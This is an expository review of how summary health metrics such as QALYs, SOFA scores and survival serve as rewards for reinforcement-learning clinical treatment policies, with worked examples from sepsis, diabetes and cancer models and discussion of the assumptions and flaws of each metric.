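# Using summary health metrics as training targets for learned clinical decision policies

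## Health scores and learned treatment policies

A learned clinical policy is a rule for choosing a patient's treatment based on what clinicians know about the patient. A computer derives the rule from patient data. Researchers have built such policies for sepsis, mechanical ventilation, anaesthesia, cancer and diabetes, mostly by reinforcement learning. In this branch of machine learning, a system receives a number called the reward after each decision and adjusts its rule to maximize the total reward. The resulting rule depends on which measure someone chooses as the reward.

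Summary health metrics are single numbers that combine several aspects of a patient's health or outcome. Examples include the organ failure scores that intensive care units record every day, the quality-adjusted life years that health economists count, and the disability grades used in stroke trials. Their designers meant them for describing patients or comparing treatments. Using one as a training target, the quantity on which the reward is based, is a newer idea, and researchers disagree about whether it is sound.

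### One patient, three decisions

Sepsis, a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure, has become the usual test case because treatment is a chain of decisions, the stakes are high, and hospitals hold large sets of records. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a system simple enough to follow by hand.

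A hypothetical 67-year-old woman enters intensive care with pneumonia and falling blood pressure. The AI Clinician divides her stay into four-hour steps. At each step, it summarizes her record with 48 variables, including her age, vital signs, laboratory results and treatment so far. Komorowski and colleagues sorted such summaries into 750 clusters, and her *state* is the cluster her summary falls into. The *action* is a pair of doses, one of intravenous fluid and one of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Each dose has five levels, so there are 25 possible actions.

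At the first decision, the patient's mean arterial pressure is 62 mmHg, and the doctor gives a large volume of fluid and no vasopressor. Four hours later, the pressure has barely changed, and the doctor cuts the fluid and starts a low dose of norepinephrine, a common vasopressor. At the third decision, the pressure is 74, her kidneys are making urine again, and the doctor leaves the dose unchanged. She recovers and is alive at 90 days. The *reward* after each of the first two decisions is zero. After the third, the last in this record, it is +100 because she survived. It would have been −100 if she had died.

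What the system maximises is the *return*, the sum of the rewards with later ones discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1. Komorowski and colleagues set it at 0.99, so the return from her first decision is 0.99² × 100, or about 98. With γ at 0.5, the same survival would count for only 25 at the first decision, and a treatment with a small immediate reward would look better by comparison. Choosing γ is therefore part of choosing the target. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) explain in *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians who read such studies, that a factor near 1 favours long-term results such as mortality, while a factor near 0 favours short-term changes in physiology.

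The *policy* in this system is a table that assigns one of the 25 actions to each of the 750 states. For each state, the algorithm estimates the expected return of every action, assuming that the policy governs all later decisions, and selects the action with the highest estimate. Because these estimates include later rewards, a reward at day 90 can affect the decision about the first litre of fluid. States from which patients tend to survive get high values, as do the actions that lead to them. The calculation reflects pain, later disability and the patient's own wishes only to the extent that they correlate with survival.

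The method also makes the strong assumption that the state holds everything relevant to what happens next. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a more recent policy, OVISS, to decide when patients already on norepinephrine should also get vasopressin, a second vasopressor. Its state has 14 variables. Murray and colleagues object that a state of this kind leaves out trends and earlier treatment, so two patients who need different care can have the same state and get the same recommendation.

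### Why the learning happens offline

Researchers cannot let a program learn vasopressor dosing by trial and error on people in shock, as they could with a game. As Zhao (2026) explains in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, most clinical work therefore relies on offline reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm learns from records of clinicians' past decisions and tries nothing new on patients. The main exceptions are low-risk applications, such as phone apps that encourage exercise, where researchers can randomise the messages. The AI Clinician learned from records of about 17,000 admissions to one teaching hospital, and its developers tested it on some 79,000 admissions to 128 other hospitals. OVISS drew on records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals.

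Medical records only partly show why doctors chose each treatment. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, give the example of very sick septic patients who receive fluids earlier than healthier ones and still do worse. An analysis that doesn't account for how sick they were will wrongly attribute the worse outcomes to the fluids. Records also contain only the actions doctors took. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, describe how algorithms that learn from a fixed set of records tend to overestimate the return of actions missing from those records. Komorowski and colleagues guarded against this by limiting the policy to actions that clinicians had taken fairly often.

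Offline learning also hides mistakes in the reward. The designer of a game-playing program can watch it play and see that something has gone wrong, while the designer of a sepsis policy sees recommended doses and an off-policy evaluation, which uses past records to estimate the return those doses would have earned. Because that estimate is calculated from the same reward, it leaves out anything that matters to patients but is missing from the reward.

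### Three families of metric

**Preference-based utilities** start from a description of how someone is living. The most familiar instrument is the EQ-5D-5L, a questionnaire on mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each has five levels, from no problems to extreme problems, so there are 3,125 possible sets of answers. A table called a value set converts the answers into a health utility, a single number on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is dead. Value sets come from surveys in which members of the public judge how bad different health states would be. Utility multiplied by time in years gives quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), so ten years at a utility of 0.7 make seven QALYs. Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) instead count the healthy years that a population loses to early death and disability, so lower is better.

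Value sets go out of date. NICE, which advises the National Health Service in England on which treatments to fund, long relied on a value set built on data from the early 1990s. Cooper, writing for NICE in *Better data for better decisions*, says one reason for the planned replacement is that the old data no longer match how people think about health. A policy trained on the old value set would have kept applying the public's preferences from the early 1990s.

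**Severity scores** grade how ill a patient is now. SOFA, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, gives 0 to 4 points to each of six organ systems (lungs, heart and circulation, liver, kidneys, brain, blood clotting), for a total of 0 to 24. Higher scores are worse. Staff usually calculate it once a day, from the worst values of the previous 24 hours. MELD, the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, uses blood tests such as bilirubin and creatinine to estimate the risk of dying within about three months, and transplant services use it to rank people waiting for a liver.

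**Outcomes** describe what happened to the patient. The simplest is death within 90 days. The modified Rankin scale, common in stroke trials, runs from 0 (no symptoms) through increasing disability to 6 (death).

The families of metrics differ considerably in how easy they are to use as rewards. SOFA is calculated from routine measurements and can change from day to day. Ninety-day survival is known only once per patient, long after the decisions that affected it. The EQ-5D requires someone to answer questions, which a sedated patient on a ventilator cannot do.

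### Describing, comparing, training

SOFA is a good example for distinguishing the purposes of a health score, because it has served three in turn. It came out of a consensus meeting in 1994. *The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score* (Moreno, Rhodes and colleagues, 2023), written by a group that includes some of its original developers, stresses that SOFA was meant to describe organ function and came with no equation for predicting death. *The SOFA score* (Lambden, Laterre and colleagues, 2019) recounts that a change of two points or more later became part of the definition of sepsis, and that the European Medicines Agency accepted changes in SOFA as a surrogate endpoint (a stand-in for outcomes that patients experience directly, such as symptoms or death) in exploratory drug trials. Designers of learned policies then used it as a reward. *medR* (2026), a paper on automated reward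 design, lists a SOFA-based reward among the standard ones for sepsis, alongside survival and a weighted mix of the two.

A score that describes patients well has to rise when they are sicker, as SOFA does. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* presents the 2025 revision, using data from 3.34 million patient encounters in nine countries. It reports a discrimination of 0.79, meaning that if we randomly picked one patient who died in intensive care and one who survived, the patient who died would have the higher first-day score about 79% of the time.

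SOFA scores can mislead when used to compare treatments, because a treatment can affect which patients get a score. Patients who die have no later SOFA scores, and many of them would have had high ones, so the trial arm with more deaths can look healthier. Lambden and colleagues cite CITRIS-ALI, a trial of vitamin C in septic patients with lung injury. Fewer patients died in the vitamin C group, but the change in SOFA showed no apparent difference between the groups in an analysis that left out the patients who died. Trial statisticians can correct for this by giving patients who die a maximum score or an added penalty, though there was no agreed rule for this.

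When a health score is used as a training reward, the policy chooses its actions by their effect on the score, so any action that raises the reward has to be good for the patient, including actions that nobody had in mind when they drew up the score. Before the second decision, the woman with pneumonia has 1 SOFA point for circulation because her blood pressure is low. Once the doctor starts norepinephrine, even at a low dose, she has 3, because the scoring table counts the drug itself. This is sensible when the score is used to describe patients, since a patient who needs a vasopressor is usually sicker than one who does not. It is also sensible in a trial if both arms aim at the same blood pressure, because the arm that needs less of the drug is doing better. In training, however, the policy controls whether the drug is given, which is one of the score's inputs. If a designer subtracts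 a point of reward for each point by which SOFA rises, the policy loses two points of reward for giving a drug that she needs.

Moreno and colleagues write that the components of the score would ideally be independent of treatment, but that this may not be possible for the heart and lungs. Treatment can also make a patient look healthier than they are. For example, a platelet transfusion raises the platelet count, which SOFA uses to measure clotting, but the score doesn't account for the transfusion. The 2025 revision ties the score more closely to care. According to *Using the SOFA 2.0 score* (Lobo, Roepke and colleagues, 2025), it now covers more vasopressors, dialysis and mechanical support of the circulation, and it treats medication for delirium as a marker of brain dysfunction. These changes are a reasonable way to describe a modern intensive care unit, but they also give a policy more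 ways to change the score by giving or withholding treatment.

Trials and learned policies also differ in scale. A trial compares two or three treatments, which doctors proposed because they had some reason to expect a benefit. A policy that picks one of 25 actions every four hours for three days has about 10²⁵ possible sequences of doses, and the reward ranks them. A flaw in the metric that involves only a few unusual sequences would hardly affect a trial. But an optimiser searches for the sequences with the highest total reward, and some may score highly because of the flaw. For example, Gottesman and colleagues note that a system rewarded only for hitting blood pressure targets may learn to overdose vasopressors and do long-term harm.

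The value set used to calculate health utilities averages the judgements of many members of the public, and NICE uses it to decide what a health service should pay for. A treatment policy trained on these utilities would apply that average to individual patients, whose own judgements may differ. A summary metric may still be a suitable training target, but a good correlation with death or a long record in trials is not enough to show that it is.

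### No natural reward

In *Reward the Reward Designer*, a 2025 position paper, Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup argue that the main obstacle to using reinforcement learning in clinical care is that medicine, unlike games, does not come with a score or a winner. Somebody has to construct, validate and interpret the reward. They call this reward engineering "the bottleneck", and they want the field to benchmark and publish it as a research contribution on a level with new algorithms.

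Zhao's review describes problems with the obvious choices of reward. Death is an important outcome but a sparse signal. A reward for short hospital stays can favour sending people home too early, and a reward for taking medication as prescribed can ignore whether the medication helps. An algorithm can optimise a weighted sum of such terms, but the weights are judgements about what matters more, whoever sets them. Zhao recommends testing how much the policy changes when the weights do. If small changes in the weights produce a very different policy, the researchers have found a problem with their specification and should not claim that one policy is best.

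A reward that is reasonable in one setting may not work in another. *medR* reports that an existing reward based on ventilator-free days gave too little signal to train on among its own patients. *A Markov decision process approach to optimizing cancer therapy using multiple modalities* (2017) sets out a treatment model that works with any reward function in which a better state of health never has a lower utility than a worse one, and it mentions QALYs and DALYs as possible measures. Many reward functions meet that condition and can recommend different treatments, so the mathematics does not determine which one to use.

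Researchers take four positions on what these policies should be trained to optimize. Some favor preference-based utilities such as the QALY, because they put length and quality of life on a single scale and are based on what people say they value. Others favor survival and severity scores, which hospitals already record and which do not require surveying anyone's preferences. A third group would infer the target from clinicians' past decisions, or ask patients and clinicians to judge between courses of treatment. A fourth group rejects a single target and would keep several objectives separate, set firm limits on what the policy may do, and leave the trade-offs to the patient and the doctor.

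## The case for training on quality-adjusted life years

Decision analysts use probability and utility theory to compare courses of action, and they applied both to medicine long before anyone trained a policy on hospital records. In *Utility Functions for Life Years and Health Status*, Pliskin, Shepard and Weinstein (1980) used coronary artery disease and chronic kidney disease as examples because the best treatment for either can depend on how a patient weighs length of life against quality of life. They applied their utility function to the decision whether to offer bypass surgery. Anyone who recommends a treatment in such a case has weighed length against quality, even if only implicitly. Decision analysts want these weights written down so that others can check them, and they want the weights to come from people's stated preferences.

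*Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) frames the same idea as reinforcement learning. In its example, the only decision is whether to prescribe a statin, a common type of cholesterol-lowering drug. The possible outcomes include a stroke or heart attack, as well as muscle damage or diarrhea from the drug. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for that patient, and the best policy maximizes expected utility. According to the paper, truly solving this problem is essentially intractable in most cases. QALYs are a workable substitute because they require only one number for each health state and the time spent in it.

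### Two treatments

A hypothetical patient with advanced cancer can choose between two treatments. Treatment A would give her five years with constant fatigue and some pain, a state with a utility of 0.60. Treatment B would give her three and a half years in much better health, with a utility of 0.90.

A: 5 × 0.60 = 3.00 QALYs

B: 3.5 × 0.90 = 3.15 QALYs

A policy trained on QALYs picks B, while one trained on survival picks A. Training on survival also weights each year of life, but the weight is always 1, however the patient feels. Few people would choose that weight. *A Markov Decision Process Model to Guide Treatment of Abdominal Aortic Aneurysms* (2016), which deals with a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery, uses QALYs because they describe health states with more nuance than a count of life-years.

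Explicit weights also show how firm a recommendation is. The two treatments tie when the utility of A's state is 0.63, since 5 × 0.63 = 3.15. A patient who minds fatigue less than most people, and puts that state at 0.70, would get 3.50 QALYs from A and should probably have it. Her doctor can ask her how much she minds fatigue, but if the policy's output is only "B", neither will know that the recommendation was so close.

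### The time trade-off

Utilities such as 0.60 and 0.90 usually come from an interview method called the time trade-off. The interviewer describes a health state and offers the respondent a hypothetical choice between ten years in that state and a shorter life in full health, both followed by death.

Suppose the interviewer first offers five years in full health. The respondent prefers the ten years in poorer health, so the interviewer raises the offer to seven, and she prefers full health. At six years she can't choose between them. If a life is worth its length multiplied by its utility, then 10 × u = 6 × 1, and u is 0.60. If she would give up no time to escape a state, its utility is 1, and the more time she would give up, the lower the utility. A modified version of the task allows values below zero for states she considers worse than being dead.

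Researchers cannot interview people about all 3,125 states of the EQ-5D-5L questionnaire, so they ask about a selection and estimate the rest with a statistical model. For the English value set published in 2016, they combined time trade-off answers with simpler choices between pairs of health states. The pairwise choices alone could not place states on the scale from 0 to 1, because they mentioned neither death nor length of life. Brouwer, in *The EQ-5D-5L valuation set for England*, found serious quality problems in the data and advised NICE to commission a new survey. He did not conclude that the values were wrong. There is no gold standard to compare them with, since nobody can observe preferences directly. This makes the values awkward to use as a training target, because when a country replaces its value set, as the UK did in 2026, the same health outcomes produce different rewards.

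Brouwer also lists known biases in the method. One is loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than one would enjoy gaining it. Another is that dividing 6 by 10 assumes the respondent cares equally about every year, while many people care less about distant years. If the respondent discounts each year by 3% compared with the year before, her ten years shrink to 8.75 and her six years to 5.57. The ratio is then 0.64 instead of 0.6, so the usual calculation makes the state look worse than she thinks it is.

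### When QALYs match a person's preferences

A policy that maximizes QALYs serves a patient well if the patient would choose whatever gives the most expected QALYs. Pliskin and colleagues worked out three conditions under which this holds. Bleichrodt, Wakker and Johannesson (1997), in *Characterizing QALYs by Risk Neutrality*, restate them for a person who lives for T years in a constant health state Q and then dies. They assume the person maximizes expected utility, and write the utility of such a life as U(Q, T).

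**Utility independence** has two parts. First, a person's choices between gambles on health should not depend on how long they have to live. Suppose a woman with a ruined hip is offered an operation that won't affect how long she lives. It has an 80% chance of letting her walk normally and a 20% chance of leaving her in a wheelchair. She would refuse it if she had twenty years to live, because she dreads spending them in a wheelchair, but accept it if she had six months, because she wants to walk at her daughter's wedding. QALYs cannot represent both choices, because length of life multiplies both sides of the comparison equally. Second, choices between gambles on length of life should not depend on the person's state of health. A man violates this condition if he avoids such gambles while he is well but accepts them when he is in severe pain.

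**Constant proportional trade-off** means that the share of remaining life a person would give up for better health is the same however much life remains. A man with severe breathlessness might give up five of his remaining twenty years to breathe normally, which gives his state a utility of 0.75. If he had one year left and his first grandchild was due in eleven months, he might refuse to give up two months, which would put the utility of the same state above 0.83. A utility obtained by asking about ten years of life can therefore be wrong for patients who have months to live.

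**Risk neutrality over life years** means that a person is indifferent between a gamble on length of life and living the gamble's average length for certain. Suppose half of patients die during an operation and the other half live ten years, while drug treatment offers four and a half years for certain in the same state of health. The operation averages five years, so a policy trained on QALYs recommends it. A father of young children may well refuse it, for example if he prefers any certain span longer than four years to the operation.

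Bleichrodt and colleagues showed that the last condition does nearly all the work. If a person is risk neutral in every health state, utility rises in a straight line with the number of years:

U(Q, T) = C(Q) + V(Q) × T

Here V(Q) is the value of a year in state Q, and C(Q) is where the line starts. They also assume what they call the zero-condition, that health state makes no difference if someone has no time left to live. All the lines therefore start at the same point, and setting that point to zero gives the QALY formula, U(Q, T) = V(Q) × T.

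The other two conditions follow from the formula. The share of life a person would give up depends only on the ratio of two values of V, and a choice between gambles on health depends only on the average of V. So neither the woman with the ruined hip nor the breathless man can be risk neutral in every health state if they accept the zero-condition. Bleichrodt and colleagues point out that critics of QALYs should challenge the assumption of risk neutrality, and studies generally find that people are not risk neutral about years of life. The three economists conclude that QALYs are at best an approximation, usable where departures from risk neutrality are not too extreme.

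The accuracy of the approximation depends on the decisions the policy makes. Adding a blood pressure tablet carries little risk of immediate death, so a patient's attitude to large gambles hardly matters. For major surgery, that attitude can determine the right choice, as it does for the father.

A designer can keep the health utilities and change how they combine. Pliskin and colleagues focused particularly on formulas with a constant attitude to proportional risk, in which utility rises with a power of the number of years, and found people's stated preferences consistent with this form. An exponent of 1 gives ordinary QALYs. An exponent of about 0.76 fits the father, who is indifferent between the operation and four certain years. With that exponent, the tenth year adds only 44% as much utility as the first, so the reward for each year has to depend on how long the patient has already lived.

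*Quantile Markov Decision Process* (2017) keeps the yearly reward unchanged but lets the algorithm maximize a chosen quantile of the total instead of the mean. Its example is deciding when to start HIV treatment, given the patient's age, immune cell count and time already on treatment. The reward at each step is the QALYs lived during it. Maximizing the tenth percentile, for instance, means choosing the policy with the best result among the unlucky patients. The father's operation has a tenth percentile of zero years, so the policy would choose the drugs. It would also choose them if successful surgery added forty years instead of ten, because a low quantile does not depend on how good the good outcomes are. Someone still has to pick the quantile, and patients will differ on that as well.

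### Yearly QALYs as a reward

QALYs appeal to people who build policies in large part because a QALY total is a sum over years, so it already has the form of a return. Treatment B's reward is 0.90 in each of the first three years and 0.45 for the last half-year. Death needs no separate penalty because the rewards stop. The system also gets a reward at every step, which 90-day survival cannot provide.

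Summing quality-adjusted life years requires an assumption that is unnecessary when health is constant. Bleichrodt and colleagues explain that when health changes over time, analysts usually assume that the value of each period is independent of the others, partly because this makes Markov models possible. A year of pain then counts the same whether it is the first or the sixth in a row. This assumption fails for patients who adapt to their illness and for those whom it wears down. A designer can partly correct for this by adding the relevant history to the state, such as the number of years since diagnosis.

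If the same sum is discounted by a factor of 0.97 a year, treatment A is worth 2.83 QALYs and treatment B 3.03. B's lead grows from 0.15 to about 0.2 because the years that A adds come last. The earlier correction to the time trade-off reduces this lead. If the survey respondents also discounted at 3%, the utilities should be about 0.64 and 0.91, and B's lead falls below 0.1. A designer who discounts the rewards but takes the utilities unchanged from a standard value set has left out this correction.

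Discounting also makes the policy somewhat more cautious about risk. Bleichrodt and colleagues note that a person who is risk neutral over discounted years is risk averse over actual years. At 3%, the father's operation is worth about 4.6 certain years instead of five. That is still more than the four and a half that the drugs offer, so the policy still recommends the operation he would refuse. Matching his preference would require a discount rate of about 8% a year, which would also reduce the weight given to every benefit or complication far in the future.

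The discount factor applies per step, so its effect depends on how long a step is. The AI Clinician used 0.99 for steps of four hours, which over a year would reduce a reward to practically nothing. Chen and Marrero (2026), in *Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, use 0.97 a year for a hypertension policy, to reflect a preference for earlier health benefits. Health twenty years away then counts for 54% of its full value. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Markov Decision Process–Based Personalized Follow-Up Planning for Type 2 Diabetes*, use 0.98 a month, equivalent to an annual discount rate of about 27%. They describe the factor as an algorithmic setting and found that other values, including no discounting, had little effect on their results. However, their model covers only twelve months. In a lifetime model, the same setting would reduce the value of health twenty years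 away to less than 1%, so the policy would give almost no weight to the patient's old age.

### A diabetes policy with a price on health

The South Korean diabetes model is a good example of a QALY reward in practice. In *Optimal treatment recommendations for diabetes patients using the Markov decision process*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2021) used national health insurance records from 2002 to 2013 for 69,446 people with diabetes. They sorted patients into 72 states based on whether they had a chronic complication, whether they had an acute one, whether they scored high on a diabetes risk scale, how long they had had the disease, and their fasting blood sugar. The policy chooses among eight prescriptions of one, two or three drugs. The researchers estimated the effect of each prescription by counting how often patients who received it moved from one state to another.

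The reward for giving prescription a to a patient who ends up in state s′ is

R(a, s′) = W × (1 − d_chronic)(1 − d_acute)(1 − d_risk)(1 − d_period) − C(a)

W is the monetary willingness to pay for one QALY, and C(a) is the cost of the drugs. Each d is a utility decrement, the amount by which a problem lowers the quality of a year. A chronic complication such as kidney or eye disease has a decrement of 0.105, an acute one such as a heart attack or dangerously low blood sugar 0.052, and a high risk score 0.071. The decrement for duration rises from 0.081 in the first four years to 0.095 and then 0.108, so this model accounts for some patient history. A recently diagnosed patient with one chronic complication and a low risk score has a utility of 0.895 × 0.919, or about 0.82. Across all 72 states, utility ranges from 0.70 to 0.92.

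The formula has the advantage of rewarding the policy only for keeping patients out of states that are worse to live in, not for lowering blood sugar itself. But none of the 72 states is death, so the policy gets no reward for prolonging patients' lives with a drug, although length of life is one of the two things a QALY measures.

The numbers also come from outside Korea, where the patient data was collected. The decrements for duration are from a Swedish study of people who developed diabetes between the ages of 15 and 34, while the average age in the Korean data was about 60. The drug costs are from an American government price list. Preference-based weights are supposed to make a policy reflect the preferences of the people it treats, but nobody asked these patients for theirs.

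With the money term in its reward, the policy is trained to maximize the insurer's net benefit, not the patient's health alone. Suppose a public insurer values a QALY at $50,000, and a second drug would cost $600 a year and raise a patient's utility by 0.01. The improvement is worth $500 a year, so adding the drug lowers the reward by $100 and the policy leaves it out. If the insurer valued a QALY at $100,000, the improvement would be worth $1,000 and the policy would prescribe the drug, even though the health benefit to the patient is the same. A public insurer has good reason to weigh costs this way, because money spent on one patient is not available for another. But a doctor who reads the policy's output as advice on what is best for the patient will sometimes be wrong.

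The resulting policy looks medically sensible. It recommends a single drug in 78% of the states without complications for men and 61% for women, and it moves toward two or three drugs as the disease gets worse. It matches doctors' most common prescription in 49 of 72 states for men and 44 for women, and one of their three most common in 63 for men and 58 for women. This agreement shows that the policy is not bizarre, but it is little evidence that the reward is a good one, since a policy that copied the doctors would agree with them in every state.

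Oh and colleagues then compared patients whose prescriptions had matched the policy's recommendations for more than half of the recorded time with patients whose prescriptions had not. In the matching group, complications came 0.93 years later for men and 0.88 years later for women. The researchers' claim that this proves the recommendations delay complications is too strong, because patients with milder disease may have been more likely to get the drugs that the policy also favors. The two groups had similar average age, weight and blood sugar, but the researchers made no further adjustment. They also made the comparison using the same national database from which they had derived the policy.

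### Weights without preferences

Decision analysts can point to the cancer model in *A Markov decision process approach to optimizing cancer therapy using multiple modalities* for what happens when nobody asks people about their preferences. Its simulations use an invented score instead of QALYs. Side effects and tumor progression each run from 0 to 10, where 10 means that the patient has died of that cause. With φ for side effects and τ for the tumor, the reward at the end of treatment is

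r = c(100 − φ²) + (1 − c)(100 − τ²)

The weight c represents how much side effects matter. In each of three periods, the policy chooses between an aggressive treatment that it can use only once, a milder one that it can repeat, and no treatment.

A patient who finishes with severe side effects and a small tumor (φ = 8, τ = 2) and another with the reverse both score 66 when c is one half. When c is one third, the first patient scores 76 and the second 56, and when c is two thirds the scores swap. The policies change accordingly, so with c at one third, the model recommends treatment over waiting in more states and uses the aggressive option more often. The modelers present this as a sign that their method behaves as clinicians would expect, and it does. Choosing c is a separate problem, and the time trade-off is an attempt to solve it.

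The invented score also has no fixed value for death. A patient who dies of side effects just as the tumor disappears (φ = 10, τ = 0) scores 50 when c is one half, while a patient who is alive with both at level 8 scores 36. A policy trained on this reward would favor some deaths over survival, even though nobody decided that it should. Health utilities can also rank a state below death, but only if survey respondents have judged it to be worse than death.

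In the base version, the reward depends only on the patient's final state, so suffering in the months before doesn't affect it. When the modelers added a reward for having few side effects in those months, the policy waited more often and delayed the aggressive treatment until the last period. A sum of QALYs would count those months without an extra term.

### Policies from 2026

Researchers are still building policies on QALYs. Of the recent ones, Chen and Marrero's hypertension policy has the cleanest reward because it leaves out money. The reward for each year is the quality weight of the patient's current condition, such as healthy or living with the effects of a stroke, minus a small amount for the burden of medication. The policy chooses among 21 intensities of treatment, from no drugs to five at standard dose. Treatment at standard dose carries a burden of 0.002, equivalent to losing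 about 18 hours of full health a year. A patient who hates taking tablets might put the burden far higher, which could change the best treatment if their risk of heart disease is low.

Chen and Marrero wanted to avoid policies that do well on average while similar patients fare very differently. Their algorithm groups patients by cardiovascular risk, finds the one with the best expected result in each group, and pulls the others toward that patient's results. In the high-risk group, the worst-off patient got 19.37 discounted QALYs. The same patient got 17.06 without the adjustment and 11.98 with Q-learning, a standard older method. All the algorithms had the same reward, so a sound target did not guarantee a good policy. The patients were simulated, with starting characteristics taken from a US health survey and everything afterward generated from published risk equations. The researchers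 warn that errors in those equations would carry over into the policy.

A breast cancer model for older patients is further from real preferences, because its QALYs are based on randomly generated quality-of-life values. Karampelesis, Denazis and colleagues (2026), in *From mechanistic models to artificial intelligence*, used data from 500 synthetic patients to train a policy that chooses between a full and a reduced dose of a cancer drug every three months. They drew the quality-of-life values from 0.6 to 0.9 for fit patients and 0.4 to 0.7 for frail ones, and subtracted 0.015 for every year of age above 75. The rewards ranged from 0.046 to 0.122 QALYs per quarter. The policy keeps fit patients on their current dose and alternates doses for frail ones, which follows from the rules that generated the data. The researchers call the model a proof of concept and plan to replace the synthetic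 data with data from a clinical trial.

The follow-up planner by Chen, Liu and colleagues uses records from 41,398 people with type 2 diabetes in Nanjing, China. Each month it chooses a clinic visit, a telephone call, a community visit or no contact. It assigns death a utility of 0 and subtracts a little utility for each kilometer the patient travels to a clinic. The projected gain over the standard four visits a year was 0.00145 QALYs per patient per year, or about half a day. The researchers call this a projection because the records cannot show that the type of contact caused the difference.

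Like the Korean model, Chen and colleagues' model converts costs into health at a fixed price, and changing that price changes the policy. With a QALY valued at three times China's GDP per person, the policy cost an extra 24.67 yuan per patient per year. With a QALY valued at one times GDP per person, the resulting policy cost an extra 18.65 yuan and produced slightly less health. Of the 24.67 yuan, 15.64 went on routine diabetes care, mainly because patients lived slightly longer. The reward therefore counts a longer life as a benefit but subtracts the cost of care during the added time. At these prices the benefit is far larger, but for a patient with expensive care and a low utility, the cost could exceed the benefit.

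Other recent work explicitly takes the payer's point of view. *Examining chronic kidney disease screening frequency among diabetics* trains a screening policy on net monetary benefit, which measures both health and costs in money. *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026), on hepatitis C treatment for people who also have HIV, assumes the policymaker wants to maximize social welfare and describes two ways to include cost. One is to subtract it from the outcome before learning, as the diabetes models do. The other is to learn a rule that ignores cost and then adjust it to what the policymaker is willing to pay. The second seems better for clinical use, because the doctor and patient can still see what the policy would recommend based on health alone.

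Policies trained on QALYs appear to be uncommon, although there seems to be no published count. Most examples are decision models for chronic diseases such as diabetes, hypertension and HIV, where a patient stays in a recognizable state for months or years and a utility for that state has already been published. Many of them run on simulated patients. Intensive care policies have been trained on other targets. *EHR-MPC* (2026), for example, compares its sepsis treatment system with policies trained to reduce either the risk of death or the SOFA score. It also points out that changing the reward of a standard policy means retraining the whole network, which is a practical obstacle to using a patient's own weights. A table of 72 states can be solved again quickly with new utilities, so the patient who rates treatment A's state at 0.70 could have her own policy, but only in a model about that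 small.

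## The case for training on survival and severity scores

Researchers can train intensive care policies on survival without rejecting quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) trained policies for setting ventilators in covid-19 patients. They write that the primary aim is quality of life, conventionally measured in QALYs. But their records held too little about patients after discharge to calculate QALYs, so they instead used survival, discharge destination and length of stay in intensive care as a rough substitute.

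Survival is a useful training target because hospitals record deaths reliably and nearly all intensive care patients hope to survive. Severity scores add frequent feedback, because a designer can recalculate a score every few hours and reward the policy long before anyone knows whether the patient will live. Many designers use both, with survival as the final reward and a score for the steps in between.

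### Survival alone

The AI Clinician, with its +100 for survival at 90 days and −100 for death, has the simplest reward of this kind, and its returns are easy to interpret. Without discounting, a patient whose chance of survival is p has an expected return of

100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100

A return of 80 therefore means a 90% chance of survival, and a return of 90 means 95%. According to *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), which describes a later rebuild of the system, Komorowski and colleagues reported values in this range. A doctor can compare such a figure with the usual survival rate for septic patients. Riachi and colleagues consider a reward like this simpler and harder to get wrong than one built on SOFA. The only weight the designer has to choose is the discount factor.

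Komorowski and colleagues found that the treatments their policy selected had a reliably higher average estimated value than those the clinicians chose. In the separate validation hospitals, mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the policy's. The mortality finding has the same weakness as the matching comparison in the Korean diabetes study.

One outcome per patient gives an algorithm little to learn from. *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2019) used records of 15,415 patients, of whom 1,880 died. The records contained more than 186,000 steps from one state to the next, or about one death for every 99 decisions. When a patient dies after a dozen decisions, the outcome doesn't show which of the doses did harm, if any did. Riachi and colleagues add that such sparse rewards increase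 the amount of data the algorithm needs and make off-policy estimates of the policy's value less stable.

### SOFA and lactate every four hours

Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, tried to solve this by adding a reward at every four-hour step. It uses the SOFA score and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen:

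r = −0.025 × [SOFA unchanged and above 0] − 0.125 × ΔSOFA − 2 × tanh(Δlactate)

Δ is the change since the previous step, and the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, so the lactate term stays between −2 and 2. At the end, the policy gets +15 if the patient survived intensive care and −15 if not.

Suppose that over one step the SOFA score of the woman with pneumonia improves from 8 to 6 and her lactate falls from 4 to 3 mmol/L.

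SOFA: −0.125 × (−2) = 0.25

Lactate: −2 × tanh(−1) = 1.52

Lactate accounts for 86% of the total of 1.77. SOFA would have to fall by 12 points, half of its scale, to add as much reward as this drop of 1 in lactate. A drop of only 0.13 in lactate adds as much as a two-point drop in SOFA. Riachi and colleagues describe the reward as based on SOFA, as people in the field usually do, but a policy trained on it learns mainly to lower lactate. SOFA has more influence in steps where lactate barely changes.

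Raghu and colleagues say they chose the coefficients and the tanh function to keep the intermediate rewards from outweighing the final one. They succeeded only narrowly, since a patient whose lactate falls from 10 to 2 in eight equal steps earns 12.2 from lactate alone, compared with 15 for surviving. They also write that a good reward should penalize high SOFA scores, but their penalty for an unchanged score is 0.025 whether the score is 1 or 20.

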